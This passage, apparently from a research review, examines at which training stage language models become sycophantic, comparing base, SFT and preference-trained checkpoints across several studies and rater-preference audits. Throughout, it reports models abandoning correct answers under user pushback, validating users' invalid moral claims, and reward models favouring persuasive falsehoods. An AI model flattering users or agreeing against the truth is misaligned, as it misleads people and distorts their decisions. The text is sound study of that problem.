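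The earlier stages had different effects on different tests. On SycEval, every base model gave in more often than its SFT checkpoint did. On opinions, the base models already leaned toward the user, and the SFT checkpoints leaned further. SmolLM3 changed in the same directions overall, but its developers put a mid-training stage on reasoning data between the base model and SFT. That stage cut its SycEval score to 24.5% and raised its opinion score to 96.1%, and SFT then partly reversed both changes. The ELEPHANT scores rose most at SFT, mainly because the models became more validating and less direct. On general advice questions, the SFT checkpoints validated the user's feelings in 65% to 84% of their replies, while people did so in 19% of theirs. The base models already often accepted the user's assumptions, which is closer to sycophancy in the strict sense.

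The claim that little happens after SFT has two sizeable exceptions. DPO made Tülu 3 side with users 7.2 points more often on opinion questions, mostly because its score on philosophy questions rose from 77% to 90%. OLMo 3's opinion score rose 11.7 points after preference training had finished, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the stage that rewards answers a program can check. Yang and colleagues don't explain this rise. Anyone who compared only the base and final models might have attributed it to preference training.

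The 92% figure slightly overstates their case. A model with no tendency to agree would score about 50% on the opinion test, so it makes more sense to count only the points above 50. Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above 50 after SFT and 42.0 above after DPO, so 83% of the final excess was already present after SFT.

Some scores also had little room to rise. SmolLM3 sided with users 91.8% of the time before its preference training began, so APO could have added at most 8.2 percentage points. Near the top of the scale, a small change in percentage points can also be a large change in odds. Tülu 3's rise from 84.8% to 92.0% roughly doubled its odds of siding with the user. Yang and colleagues don't discuss this ceiling. But the ceiling can't explain the SycEval results, where all three scores had plenty of room to rise and two fell.

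The ELEPHANT average also omits some ratings. One of them measures how often a model avoids giving direct guidance to people whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong. DPO raised this rating by 18.1 points in OLMo 3 and 15.7 in Tülu 3. Other omitted ratings fell, and the average of all seven ratings still changed little, by −1.3 points for SmolLM3, +1.2 for OLMo 3 and +1.5 for Tülu 3.

### Looking for sycophancy in the training data

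The benchmarks show when sycophancy appears, but not which training data caused it. To investigate that, Yang and colleagues looked at the models' activations, the lists of numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text.

They took 450 of the opinion questions and ran each one through the model twice, once followed by the answer that agreed with the user and once by the other answer. They then subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged the differences:

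v = average of [a(agreeing answer) − a(other answer)]

The question is the same both times, so its contribution cancels out. The agreeing answer was option A in half the questions and option B in the rest, so v shouldn't simply represent the letter of the answer. The researchers call v a sycophancy direction.

To test whether v affects behaviour, they next added it to each model's activations while the model answered 20 new prompts from users with bad ideas, such as a plan to propose during a best friend's wedding vows. A GPT model rated the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. At the highest strength, the average rating rose from 23 to 50 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3, but only from 27 to 28 for OLMo 3. Adding v at a different layer raised OLMo 3's average to about 35. Random directions of the same size had little effect on average.

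Finally, they ran samples of the training data through each finished model and gave every example a score:

s(x) = (ā(x) − μ) · v̂

Here ā(x) is the average activation over the response in example x, μ is the average over all the sampled training data, and v̂ is v scaled to length one. A typical example scores zero, and a positive score means the response activates the sycophancy direction more than usual.

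| Model | Average score of SFT data | Average score of preference data | Chosen minus rejected answers | SFT examples seen per preference pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | +0.025 | +0.025 | +0.025 | 43 |
| OLMo 3 | +0.052 | +0.066 | +0.020 | 17 |
| Tülu 3 | +0.014 | +0.001 | +0.021 | 7 |

SFT data scored about as high per example as preference data in SmolLM3, somewhat lower in OLMo 3 and higher in Tülu 3. Since the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, Yang and colleagues argue that most of their exposure to sycophancy came from SFT. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were SFT datasets.

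But exposure is a poor way to compare the two stages. In SFT, a model learns to imitate every example, so the average score of the data matters. In DPO, the difference between chosen and rejected answers matters, and chosen answers scored higher in all three families. This favours the opposing view, that preference data push models toward sycophancy. A consistent push from a few hundred thousand pairs could have more effect than imitating a larger number of examples, and counting examples can't show which effect is bigger.

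It's also doubtful that the direction measures only sycophancy. A typical example from OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset is an arithmetic problem about a farmer, Mr. Johnson, who weighs his cows to check a news report. The equivalent from Tülu 3 is about what Mr. Johnson will spend on a trip to the pool. Neither problem gives the model anyone to flatter. Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring examples often contain named people and words like "glad" and "fun", so the score may partly reflect positive tone. In multiple-choice tests, steering strongly with v also made models pick "Agree" even when agreeing with the user meant picking "Disagree". The researchers describe the scores as suggestive rather than causal, and the benchmarks are much better evidence for their view.

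### Are base models sycophantic?

The idea that sycophancy precedes preference training goes back to a 2022 paper by Perez and colleagues, who found that Anthropic's larger models agreed with users much more than its smaller ones did, even with no RLHF. The amount of RLHF made little difference.

The blogger nostalgebraist found this startling, because a base model only continues text and would seem to have no reason to predict that an unknown assistant shares the user's opinions. In *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), nostalgebraist put the questions about language research to OpenAI's base models. The answers matched the user's opinion 53.7% of the time for davinci and 53.5% for the newer davinci-002, and larger models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones. An OpenAI employee replied that the base version of GPT-4 scored 56.7%. Two of the company's instruction-tuned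 models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic.

Readers proposed several explanations for the conflict with Anthropic's result. Two were the way answers were counted and the wording at the end of the prompt, but changing these shifted the OpenAI scores only slightly. Another was that Anthropic's "zero RLHF" model had already learned to act as a polite assistant, though the paper's wording suggests it was an ordinary base model.

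The results from 2026 fall between these two positions. On the same questions, Yang and colleagues' three base models sided with the user between 67% and 78% of the time, well above OpenAI's figures, though all three did so even more often by the end of SFT. Part of the gap with OpenAI's figures may come from method, since nostalgebraist measured the probabilities of the two answers, while Yang and colleagues judged written replies and dropped those that took no clear side.

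What counts as a "base model" may matter too. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open models through 741 checkpoints. They showed each checkpoint a short moral dilemma, inserted a verdict as the assistant's first answer, and had the user disagree. They compared how often the verdict flipped after the disagreement and after a neutral remark.

In most of the 30 models, this kind of yielding appeared before SFT. In OLMo 3 7B, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a flip by 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of pretraining. The effect reached 59 points within 2,000 training steps of the second stage, whose data included instructions and responses. In Apertus 8B, the effect stayed fairly low throughout pretraining and rose from 10 to 27 points at SFT.

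So a recent base model may already have been trained on many examples of assistants answering users. If the base models that Anthropic and OpenAI tested differed in this way, that could explain some of the old disagreement. This is a guess, because neither company has published its pretraining data.

#### Deferring to a claim and giving in to an objection

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that researchers have been mixing up two behaviours. The team tested 13 checkpoints of five open models on multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each option directly.

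One test put a claim before the question, such as "I think the answer is B." Every base model shifted toward the option in the claim, and each shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Some of this shift is hardly deference, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of the professor's statement.

In the other test, the model answered first and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that could do this task mostly kept their answers. All the later checkpoints built on them dropped correct answers more often. This increase was already present after SFT, and Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint dropped correct answers more often than its DPO checkpoint. In OLMo 2, whose base model couldn't do the task, the rate rose from SFT to DPO and again in the final stage.

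This distinction explains why some researchers blame pretraining and others blame what comes after it. It doesn't explain why Perez and colleagues differ from nostalgebraist, since both tested whether models agree with an opinion in the prompt.

Yao and colleagues also show why a falling score can mislead. A model's lead is the logarithm of the probability of its own answer divided by that of the suggested one. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the suggestion erases this lead. Suppose a base model gives its own answer 60% and the suggested answer 20%. Its lead is ln 3, or 1.1, so a suggestion that shifts it by 1.5 changes the answer. After further training, the probabilities might be 95% and 1%, for a lead of 4.6. A suggestion could then shift the lead by 3, twice as much as before, without changing the answer.

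In their experiments, later training made the typical lead two to twenty times larger. The drop in SycEval scores from base to SFT may therefore mean only that the models became more confident in their answers. SycEval also pools claims placed before the question with objections placed after the answer, so its overall score can't separate the two behaviours.

Some evidence doesn't fit Yao and colleagues' account. Huang and Cai found that many base models did give in to objections, though the verdicts Huang and Cai planted may have been easier for the models to abandon than answers they had reached themselves. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), report that base models generally yield much less than finished models to hints and other misleading cues. They attribute the difference to "alignment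 tuning", a term that covers both SFT and preference training. According to Huang and Cai, the same team found that SFT largely established the relevant directions in OLMo 2's activations.

Base models are also hard to score. Many of their ELEPHANT replies were garbled, so Yang and colleagues kept only the coherent ones, between 15% and 48% of the total depending on the model and question set. This filter raised the base models' scores considerably. On general advice questions, the OLMo 3 base model's validation rate rose from 26% to 47%. In a separate test, where models had to say whether a person was in the wrong, the OLMo 3 base model excused almost everyone and the SmolLM3 base model excused almost no one, regardless of the story. Comparing SFT checkpoints with preference-trained ones avoids most of these problems because both write fluent replies.

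Signs of sycophancy may appear inside a model very early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues extracted sycophancy directions from early OLMo 3 checkpoints and added them to the finished model. The directions extracted after 420 billion and 1.05 trillion tokens made it significantly more sycophantic, but three others from the same period had no significant effect (p = 0.06 to 0.37). The two effective directions show only that the early model represents something related to sycophancy, and it may not behave sycophantically yet.

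### A preference stage that did increase sycophancy

The most serious counterexample comes from OLMo 3, one of the models that Yang and colleagues studied. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly. They objected to its answers in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" and "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong." The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. The final training stage made little difference.

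On SycEval, the same DPO stage had added only 3.3 points, most likely because SycEval's arguments are more forceful. They always name a wrong answer, often with invented evidence, and OLMo 3 was already giving in to 60% of them after SFT. Blank and colleagues found that naming an alternative made every model give in more often, so their gentler objections probably made a difference easier to detect.

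Both teams found that the official DPO stage made Tülu 3 slightly less likely to give in. The two models' developers built their preference data differently. GPT-4.1 compared answers for about half of OLMo 3's pairs, but most of the rest had no rater. For these pairs, the developers labelled an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as chosen and one from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B as rejected, assuming that the large model would usually write the better answer.

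The large model was also 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on only these pairs, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, it gave in 0.6% of the time. Training Tülu 3 on preference data rebuilt with the same two models raised its rate to more than double what it was after SFT.

The answers in OLMo 3's preference data don't look sycophantic. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for the sycophancy didn't reduce it. The larger model's sycophancy seems to pass to the student through slight differences spread over the whole dataset, which wouldn't be visible in individual answers.

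This is strong evidence that preference training can greatly increase sycophancy, but it is not evidence that raters like sycophancy, because the pairs with the largest effect involved no raters. Yang and colleagues' title, *Don't Blame The Preferences*, could therefore be right about raters' preferences even for a model that became sycophantic because of preference training.

Preference training may also change which questions a model gives in on, even if its average score hardly changes. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions finished models give in on from earlier checkpoints. For Tülu 3 8B, predicting from the DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the error that remained after accounting for how the model behaves without pressure, while predicting from a different model built on the same base removed only 19%. The SFT checkpoints of such models generally predicted part of the pattern,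 and the DPO checkpoints predicted most of it. Comparing average scores, as Yang and colleagues did, can't reveal a change in this pattern.

None of these experiments tested classic RLHF, in which the model learns from answers it generates during training. Blank and colleagues found similar or larger increases with six other training methods, but all six, like DPO, use fixed data.

In the best-known case of sycophancy, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because users found it obsequious. The DeepLearning.AI article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company said it had overtrained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which weakened the influence of other reward models. Yang and colleagues' three models had no comparable training. The researchers acknowledge that their models are small and may not represent larger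 ones, but they don't address the difference between fixed data and online reinforcement learning.

### Raters' tastes inside the SFT data

A model that is sycophantic before its own preference training may still have learned the habit indirectly, from another model's raters. Suppose raters at one company slightly prefer replies that praise a baker's business plan, and the company's model learns to praise business plans. A second developer then uses that model's replies as SFT examples. The new model learns to praise plans too, before any rater has seen its answers. Tests of its checkpoints would correctly show that it became sycophantic during SFT, but the original cause would be the first company's preference data.

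This could easily have happened with these models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models that had themselves been through preference training wrote a sizeable portion of the SFT data. Several of SmolLM3's SFT datasets have Qwen3-32B in their names, the model whose sycophancy passed to OLMo 3 in Blank and colleagues' experiments.

Blank and colleagues also showed that imitation can transmit some sycophancy. When they fine-tuned OLMo 3 on only the chosen answers from its preference data, it became more likely to give in, though the increase was less than half that from DPO. SFT apparently transmits less sycophancy per example than DPO, but developers use far more SFT examples. The experiment doesn't show where the models that wrote the answers got their own sycophancy.

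To look for an earlier source of the sycophancy, Yang and colleagues did a preliminary test on pairs of human-written Reddit replies. They scored the replies along the sycophancy direction and used votes to identify which one readers preferred. The replies scored lower than either the SFT or the preference data, but people write differently from chatbots, so the researchers consider the difference within each pair more informative. The preferred reply scored higher by 0.006 to 0.010 on average, roughly a quarter to a half of the gap in the models' own preference data, and it was the higher-scoring reply in only 52% or 53% of pairs. This suggests that readers slightly prefer sycophantic replies, if the score measures sycophancy at all. It doesn't show how much the frontier models had learned from their raters.

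A better test would fine-tune two copies of a base model on different answers to the same prompts. The first copy would train on answers written by people, or by a model with no preference training anywhere in its history, and the second on answers written by a preference-trained model. If both copies were equally sycophantic, raters' tastes would be an unlikely source of the sycophancy. If the second were much more sycophantic, developers could be picking up the effects of other companies' preference data whenever they fine-tune on a chatbot's answers.

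## Whether raters reward agreement when the user is wrong

A rater who picks the answer "It adds up" is correct if the baker's budget adds up, so the choice is a problem only if the budget leaves out the rent. A general preference for agreeable answers is therefore weak evidence that training on preference data makes models sycophantic. Researchers first have to separate the cases where users were right from those where they were wrong.

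Raters who care only about accuracy can appear to prefer agreement if an audit doesn't separate cases where the user is right from cases where the user is wrong. As a hypothetical example, suppose users are right in 80 conversations out of 100, and raters judge accuracy correctly 70% of the time. An answer that agrees with the user then wins 70% of comparisons when the user is right and 30% when the user is wrong, or 62% overall (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30).

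The competing explanations lead to different predictions for the 20 conversations in which the user is wrong. If raters' choices teach models to be sycophantic, agreeing answers should win many of those comparisons too. If models mostly learn sycophancy in pretraining and SFT, raters needn't favour it, and their choices might even discourage it.

### Agreement as a predictor of raters' choices

The claim that raters reward sycophancy rests largely on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023). The researchers first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found that all five were sycophantic. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user expressed doubt. Since the developers had trained all five on human feedback, the researchers then examined the feedback.

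They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression:

P(A beats B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. Each α is the effect of that feature with the others held equal. The researchers assumed in advance that most effects were close to zero, so a feature needed strong evidence in the data to get a large α. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it wasn't trained on, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (72%).

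Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred, although its rank depended on the set-up. The effects were small, however, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Other things being equal, raters also preferred truthful answers.

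These two preferences conflict when the user is wrong. Compared with an honest correction, "It adds up" appeals to raters more because it matches the baker's belief, but less because it is untrue. If the two effects were equally large, raters would split evenly. But the regression only adds the effects, so it assumes that agreement has the same effect whether the user is right or wrong. Testing that assumption would have required a separate term for agreement with false beliefs.

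In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for subtler kinds of agreement, where there may be no fact to check. Their benchmark draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image people try to keep up in front of others. A model can protect a user's face by affirming it or by avoiding challenging it. The researchers tested models and also scored chosen and rejected answers from existing preference datasets on three of the benchmark's behaviours: validation, indirectness and accepting the user's framing.

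One sample had pairs of answers to 1,445 requests for advice, drawn from PRISM, UltraFeedback and LMSYS (a collection of chatbot conversations). The other had 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF.

| Behaviour | Advice: chosen | Advice: rejected | HH-RLHF: chosen | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

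In both samples, chosen and rejected answers differed significantly in validation and indirectness, but not in framing, which here means accepting a questionable premise. Cheng and colleagues conclude that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. However, framing, the one behaviour that showed no significant difference, is the closest of the three to sycophancy in the strict sense.

The preprint of the study, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), had a similar result on a slightly smaller sample of 1,404 advice requests, about two-thirds of them from PRISM. It also tested for "indirect action", which means suggesting only ways to cope when the situation may call for something firmer, such as leaving a bad relationship. Raters showed no preference on this measure either, so they seem to have preferred gentler wording but not weaker advice.

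The scores come from GPT-4o, which agreed with a majority of three human annotators at least 83% of the time on each behaviour. Random errors of that size would make the gaps look smaller than they are. For example, if GPT-4o mislabelled 17% of answers in both directions, a true gap of 7.6 points would appear as 5. A gap of 7.6 points would still be modest, and some of the validation may have been warranted.

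### Persuasive agreement with false beliefs

Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the user was always wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from the TruthfulQA test and from *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast that debunks health fads. The researchers generated the rest with GPT-4 and then checked them. In each prompt, a user stated one of the misconceptions and asked for a comment.

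The researchers used three kinds of answer: a short correction with no explanation, a correction that explained the mistake, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing answer as appealing as possible, they had a model write 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

They first used the reward model from Claude 2's training as a judge. It scored the sycophantic answer above the short correction for 95% of misconceptions. That isn't quite as bad as it sounds, because the short corrections lacked any detail, and a reward model that likes thorough answers could prefer the longer one without any special liking for agreement. The comparison with the explained correction is fairer. The reward model usually preferred the correction, but for the hardest misconceptions it preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. ("Hardest" here means the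 false claims that Claude 2 thought most likely to be true.)

The researchers then had five crowdworkers judge each pair of answers, one sycophantic and one that corrected the user and explained why. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access or other fact-checking tools, so many may have been unable to tell which answer was true. If the workers had wanted flattery, they would probably have chosen it on easy questions too.

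The remedy depends on why raters reward agreement. If they like flattery, developers could ask them to judge accuracy instead. If they can't recognise a well-argued falsehood, new instructions won't help much, and raters would need better tools or more expertise. Sharma and colleagues conclude that non-expert feedback alone may not be enough to remove sycophancy.

The experiment was also close to a worst case, since few answers in ordinary preference data are the best of 4,096 attempts to make a false claim convincing. The crowdworkers were judging a stranger's misconception, so they had no belief of their own to defend.

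### Sorting real conversations by whether the user was right

A group of researchers at Meta examined the question on a much larger scale in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They built an automated grader to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement, and applied it to Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. (Some of them had also helped to build Community Alignment.)

The grader is a language model with detailed instructions. In the first of two stages, it finds each claim the user makes and labels it as valid, partially valid, invalid ("The Great Wall of China is visible from space"), unsupported ("Turmeric cures arthritis"), contested ("Remote work is more productive"), unverifiable ("My boss yelled at me today"), or religious or value-based. The grader also judges how open the user seems to disagreement and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

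The second stage scores the model's answer on a seven-step scale of agreeability, from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). The middle steps include asking a clarifying question and leaving out a relevant concern. Combining this score with the validity label shows whether the answer went along with something it should have challenged, or objected to a valid claim.

The researchers checked the grader against human judgments of whether an answer agreed inappropriately. On 299 answers, it matched the majority vote of three of the researchers 92% of the time. It flagged all 131 answers that the majority considered inappropriate, but wrongly flagged another 24. On 99 further examples that five experts had judged, it was right 92.9% of the time.

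These checks don't cover the audit's main measure, a judgment of which of two answers is more agreeable. When the researchers regraded pairs with two other models, any two graders gave the same verdict only 54% to 61% of the time, counting "equal" as a verdict. But all three graders rated the chosen answers more agreeable on average in every dataset, so the disagreements cast more doubt on the size of the effects than on their direction.

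The audit covered 41,783 conversations in which the user made at least one claim. Community Alignment's four-way choices were converted into 32,891 pairs. The "margin" is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
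| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. When the two answers differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Simple sentiment audits produce results in a similar range.

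The researchers also point out that Community Alignment's raters picked an answer that was more agreeable than all three alternatives only 5.3% of the time. Random choice among four answers would produce a rate of 25% if every set had a single most agreeable answer, but most sets probably didn't. If only a fifth of them did, random choice would produce 5%.

Next, the researchers divided the conversations by the validity of the claims and by subject. These are some of the margins, in percentage points:

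| Claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

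The positive margins in the first two rows are harmless, because raters who cared only about accuracy would produce them too. The fifth row is the most important. When users made invalid claims in moral or interpersonal conversations, Arena voters strongly preferred agreement, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers slightly preferred it, and Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it.

### Weak overall, or strong where it does harm?

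The Meta researchers think their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Overall margins are small, and many of the positive ones occur where agreement is appropriate. They think preference data can favor sycophancy, but only for certain combinations of claims, users and instructions.

Someone more worried about preference data could draw the opposite conclusion from the same table. Flattery can do harm on moral or interpersonal questions, for instance when a model tells a user who has mistreated a friend that the friend is to blame. In Chatbot Arena, the margin on these questions was nearly three times the dataset's average. Arena voters also favoured agreement more when the stakes were high (+16.3) than when they were low (+7.8). In HH-RLHF, the pattern was reversed (+2.9 at high stakes and +12.5 at low stakes).

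The +23.4 is an imprecise estimate. It is the largest of the subject margins the researchers highlight, and the most extreme of many results tends to be partly luck. They report only that it is based on more than 100 pairs. With 100 pairs, half of them ties, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 13 points in either direction, so the margin would still be clearly positive but could be as low as 10 or as high as 36. A margin of −2.3 from that few pairs would be indistinguishable from zero.

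It's also unclear how many of these conversations contain a false moral claim. Users made 2.5 claims per Arena conversation on average, and each conversation seems to get the label of its worst claim. If a user combined a reasonable moral judgment with a false statistic, the conversation would count as both "invalid" and "moral".

The figures for agreement that the grader considered inappropriate address the question more directly, and they use each full dataset. In some pairs, only one answer wrongly agreed with the user, and in others, only one objected to something the user had right. The table shows how often raters chose the answer with the mistake, calculated from the results in *From Preference Data to Personalization*.

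| Dataset | Chose the answer that wrongly agreed | Chose the answer that wrongly objected |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

The first column supports the weak reading, because raters barely preferred answers that wrongly agreed, choosing them about half the time. But raters who noticed and cared about the mistake would have chosen those answers much less often. Raters did penalise answers that wrongly objected, especially in Chatbot Arena, where such answers lost about three comparisons in four.

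This asymmetry could push a model toward agreement even if no rater likes flattery. Suppose a model can't distinguish a complete baker's budget from an incomplete one. The Arena figures suggest that calling a bad budget good would change its Bradley-Terry score by about +0.2 on average, while calling a good budget bad would change it by about −1.0. The model would score best by agreeing whenever it was unsure.

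That calculation assumes the mistakes caused the wins and losses, which the audit can't confirm. Answers that wrongly object may also be worse in other ways, perhaps because weaker models wrote them. And if the grader marked some agreement as wrong when it was fine, raters had no reason to avoid it, and the true figures in the first column could be lower.

The Meta researchers note that a model could also learn to associate agreement with reward in general from the valid claims, where raters may reward agreement because the user is right. A reward model that judged every claim correctly would avoid this, but one that detected agreement more easily than truth might not. The researchers didn't train any models on these human choices, so the audit doesn't show how much this happens.

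### What raters favour when nobody picks the traits in advance

These audits all tested for agreement specifically. Movva and colleagues instead identified traits from the data, without choosing them in advance, in seven datasets that included Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment and a set of Reddit comments with their votes.

For each pair, they subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that represents each difference using a few features from a list of 32. They had a language model write a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", based on examples with high values of that feature. Finally, they used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning after accounting for length.

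Raters most consistently preferred direct, relevant answers and structured formatting, which have little to do with flattery. In Community Alignment, answers with concrete suggestions won 36 percentage points more often than answers that turned the question into an ethical or philosophical critique, and lists won 48 points more often than prose. Arena voters most disliked refusals (−31 points).

The researchers list no feature that is simply "agrees with the user", and the closest ones had small effects. HH-RLHF's raters preferred substantive advice to brief, enthusiastic affirmation by 6 points, and expressions of affirmation or good wishes made no difference. On Reddit, cautionary and corrective advice had no effect either. Community Alignment's raters did prefer optimistic answers that left out criticism, by 12 points. This is compatible with the Meta audit, which found almost no preference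 for agreement in that dataset, because an optimistic answer needn't endorse anything the user said.

The method isn't well suited to finding sycophancy, though, because it uses only the embeddings of the answers, and agreement also depends on what the user said. Without the baker's message, we can't tell whether "It adds up" is a correction or a capitulation. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, so their results offer little evidence about factual mistakes. The features also leave much of what HH-RLHF's raters wanted unexplained. They captured only 30% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance in predicting those raters' choices, compared with 93% in Chatbot Arena.

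The list is more useful for comparing datasets, because raters' preferences often conflict between them. Flippant jokes helped answers win on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but hurt them in HH-RLHF. Arena voters liked an informal tone, which PRISM's participants disliked more than anything else the researchers compared. Reddit voters preferred answers that took a critical stance and emphasised harms, a trait the researchers describe as anti-sycophantic. Community Alignment's annotators disliked this trait.

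Some of these conflicts may help explain the Meta audit's most striking result. Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters overwhelmingly preferred answers that complied with toxic or sexual requests to answers that refused. HH-RLHF's raters preferred refusals when requests were violent or illegal, and complying reduced an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. An invalid moral claim could easily accompany such a request, and a refusal would probably count as less agreeable than an answer that complied. If so, part of the gap between +23.4 and +3.4 reflects attitudes to refusals and lectures. Removing refusals from the Arena sample and recalculating the margin would show how much.

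Raters who reject an unwelcome correction may be objecting to its relevance or manner rather than to its disagreement with the user. For comparison, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability lost badly in Community Alignment (−34 points), although three-quarters of its annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that these answers lost because nobody had asked about sustainability. One rejected answer, to a request for formal outfits, began by saying that fashion choices should put sustainability first.

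### Whose question the rater is judging

HH-RLHF's raters were crowdworkers paid to play the part of a user, whereas Arena's voters were real users. The Meta researchers suggest that Arena voters may pick the answer they personally like, while Community Alignment's set-up may encourage people to think more about values.

Users also differ between datasets, and Chatbot Arena has the largest share who seem closed to disagreement. Raters generally favoured agreement more in conversations with such users. When Arena users made invalid claims but welcomed criticism, the margin fell to −3.5. That makes sense if voters reward getting what they asked for, whether reassurance or an honest opinion.

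Subject matter also contributes to the difference between datasets. In the Meta sample, 37% of Community Alignment conversations included a claim about the user's own character or abilities, compared with about 10% in Chatbot Arena and 13% in HH-RLHF. Factual claims appeared in 59% of Community Alignment conversations and about 90% of those in the other two datasets. Language doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Community Alignment's margin was just as close to zero in English alone (+0.7).

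The origin of the answers may also matter. Community Alignment's answers were varied by design to represent different values, so they may take different approaches to a user's problem while agreeing with the user to a similar degree. That would help explain why 70% of pairs were ties, but not why raters had so little preference in the other 30%.

Community Alignment's average margin is near zero, but the margin varies within the dataset. Among US annotators, it was +10.1 for invalid factual claims and +3.4 for valid ones. The +10.1 figure is based on 375 pairs from only about 125 choices, so its confidence interval extends at least 7 points in either direction, and probably more. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the dataset as proof that careful annotation removes the problem.

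People may also reward agreement more when they are rating answers to their own prompts. A baker may be embarrassed when an answer corrects their budget, but a stranger rating that answer has no reason to be. This would fit the high margins in Chatbot Arena, and perhaps the preference for criticism on Reddit, where most voters didn't ask the question. It also fits *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Science*, 2026), which found, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization*, that users can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships with other people. Cheng and colleagues, some of whom worked on both studies, add that validation made people less likely to take responsibility for their actions and apologise.

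There is also evidence against the idea that raters favor agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers wrote their own messages, yet they only slightly preferred agreement when moral or interpersonal claims were invalid. Many of Community Alignment's annotators also wrote their own prompts, and their overall preference for agreement was the weakest of all the datasets. People who write their own prompts also have a reason to want the truth, as the baker does because he or she will have to pay the rent.

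This is still a conjecture. Comparing datasets can't settle it because their prompts, answers, instructions and raters all differ at once. A proper test would have people who made a mistake in a real question choose between two answers of similar length and warmth, one that corrects the mistake and one that goes along with it. A stranger would judge the same pair. The researchers could also ask half of each group which answer they liked more and the other half which was more accurate. If the people who asked the questions chose agreement more often than strangers did, votes and thumbs-up reactions from ordinary users would be riskier training data than the judgments of people with no stake in the question.

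## Whether training turns a small tilt in the data into a large change in behaviour

In the audits, raters chose answers that wrongly agreed with the user only 50% to 58% of the time. A tilt that small would make little difference if chatbots simply reproduced raters' choices, but it changes a model's answers more as the optimisation gets stronger (as 1/β increases).

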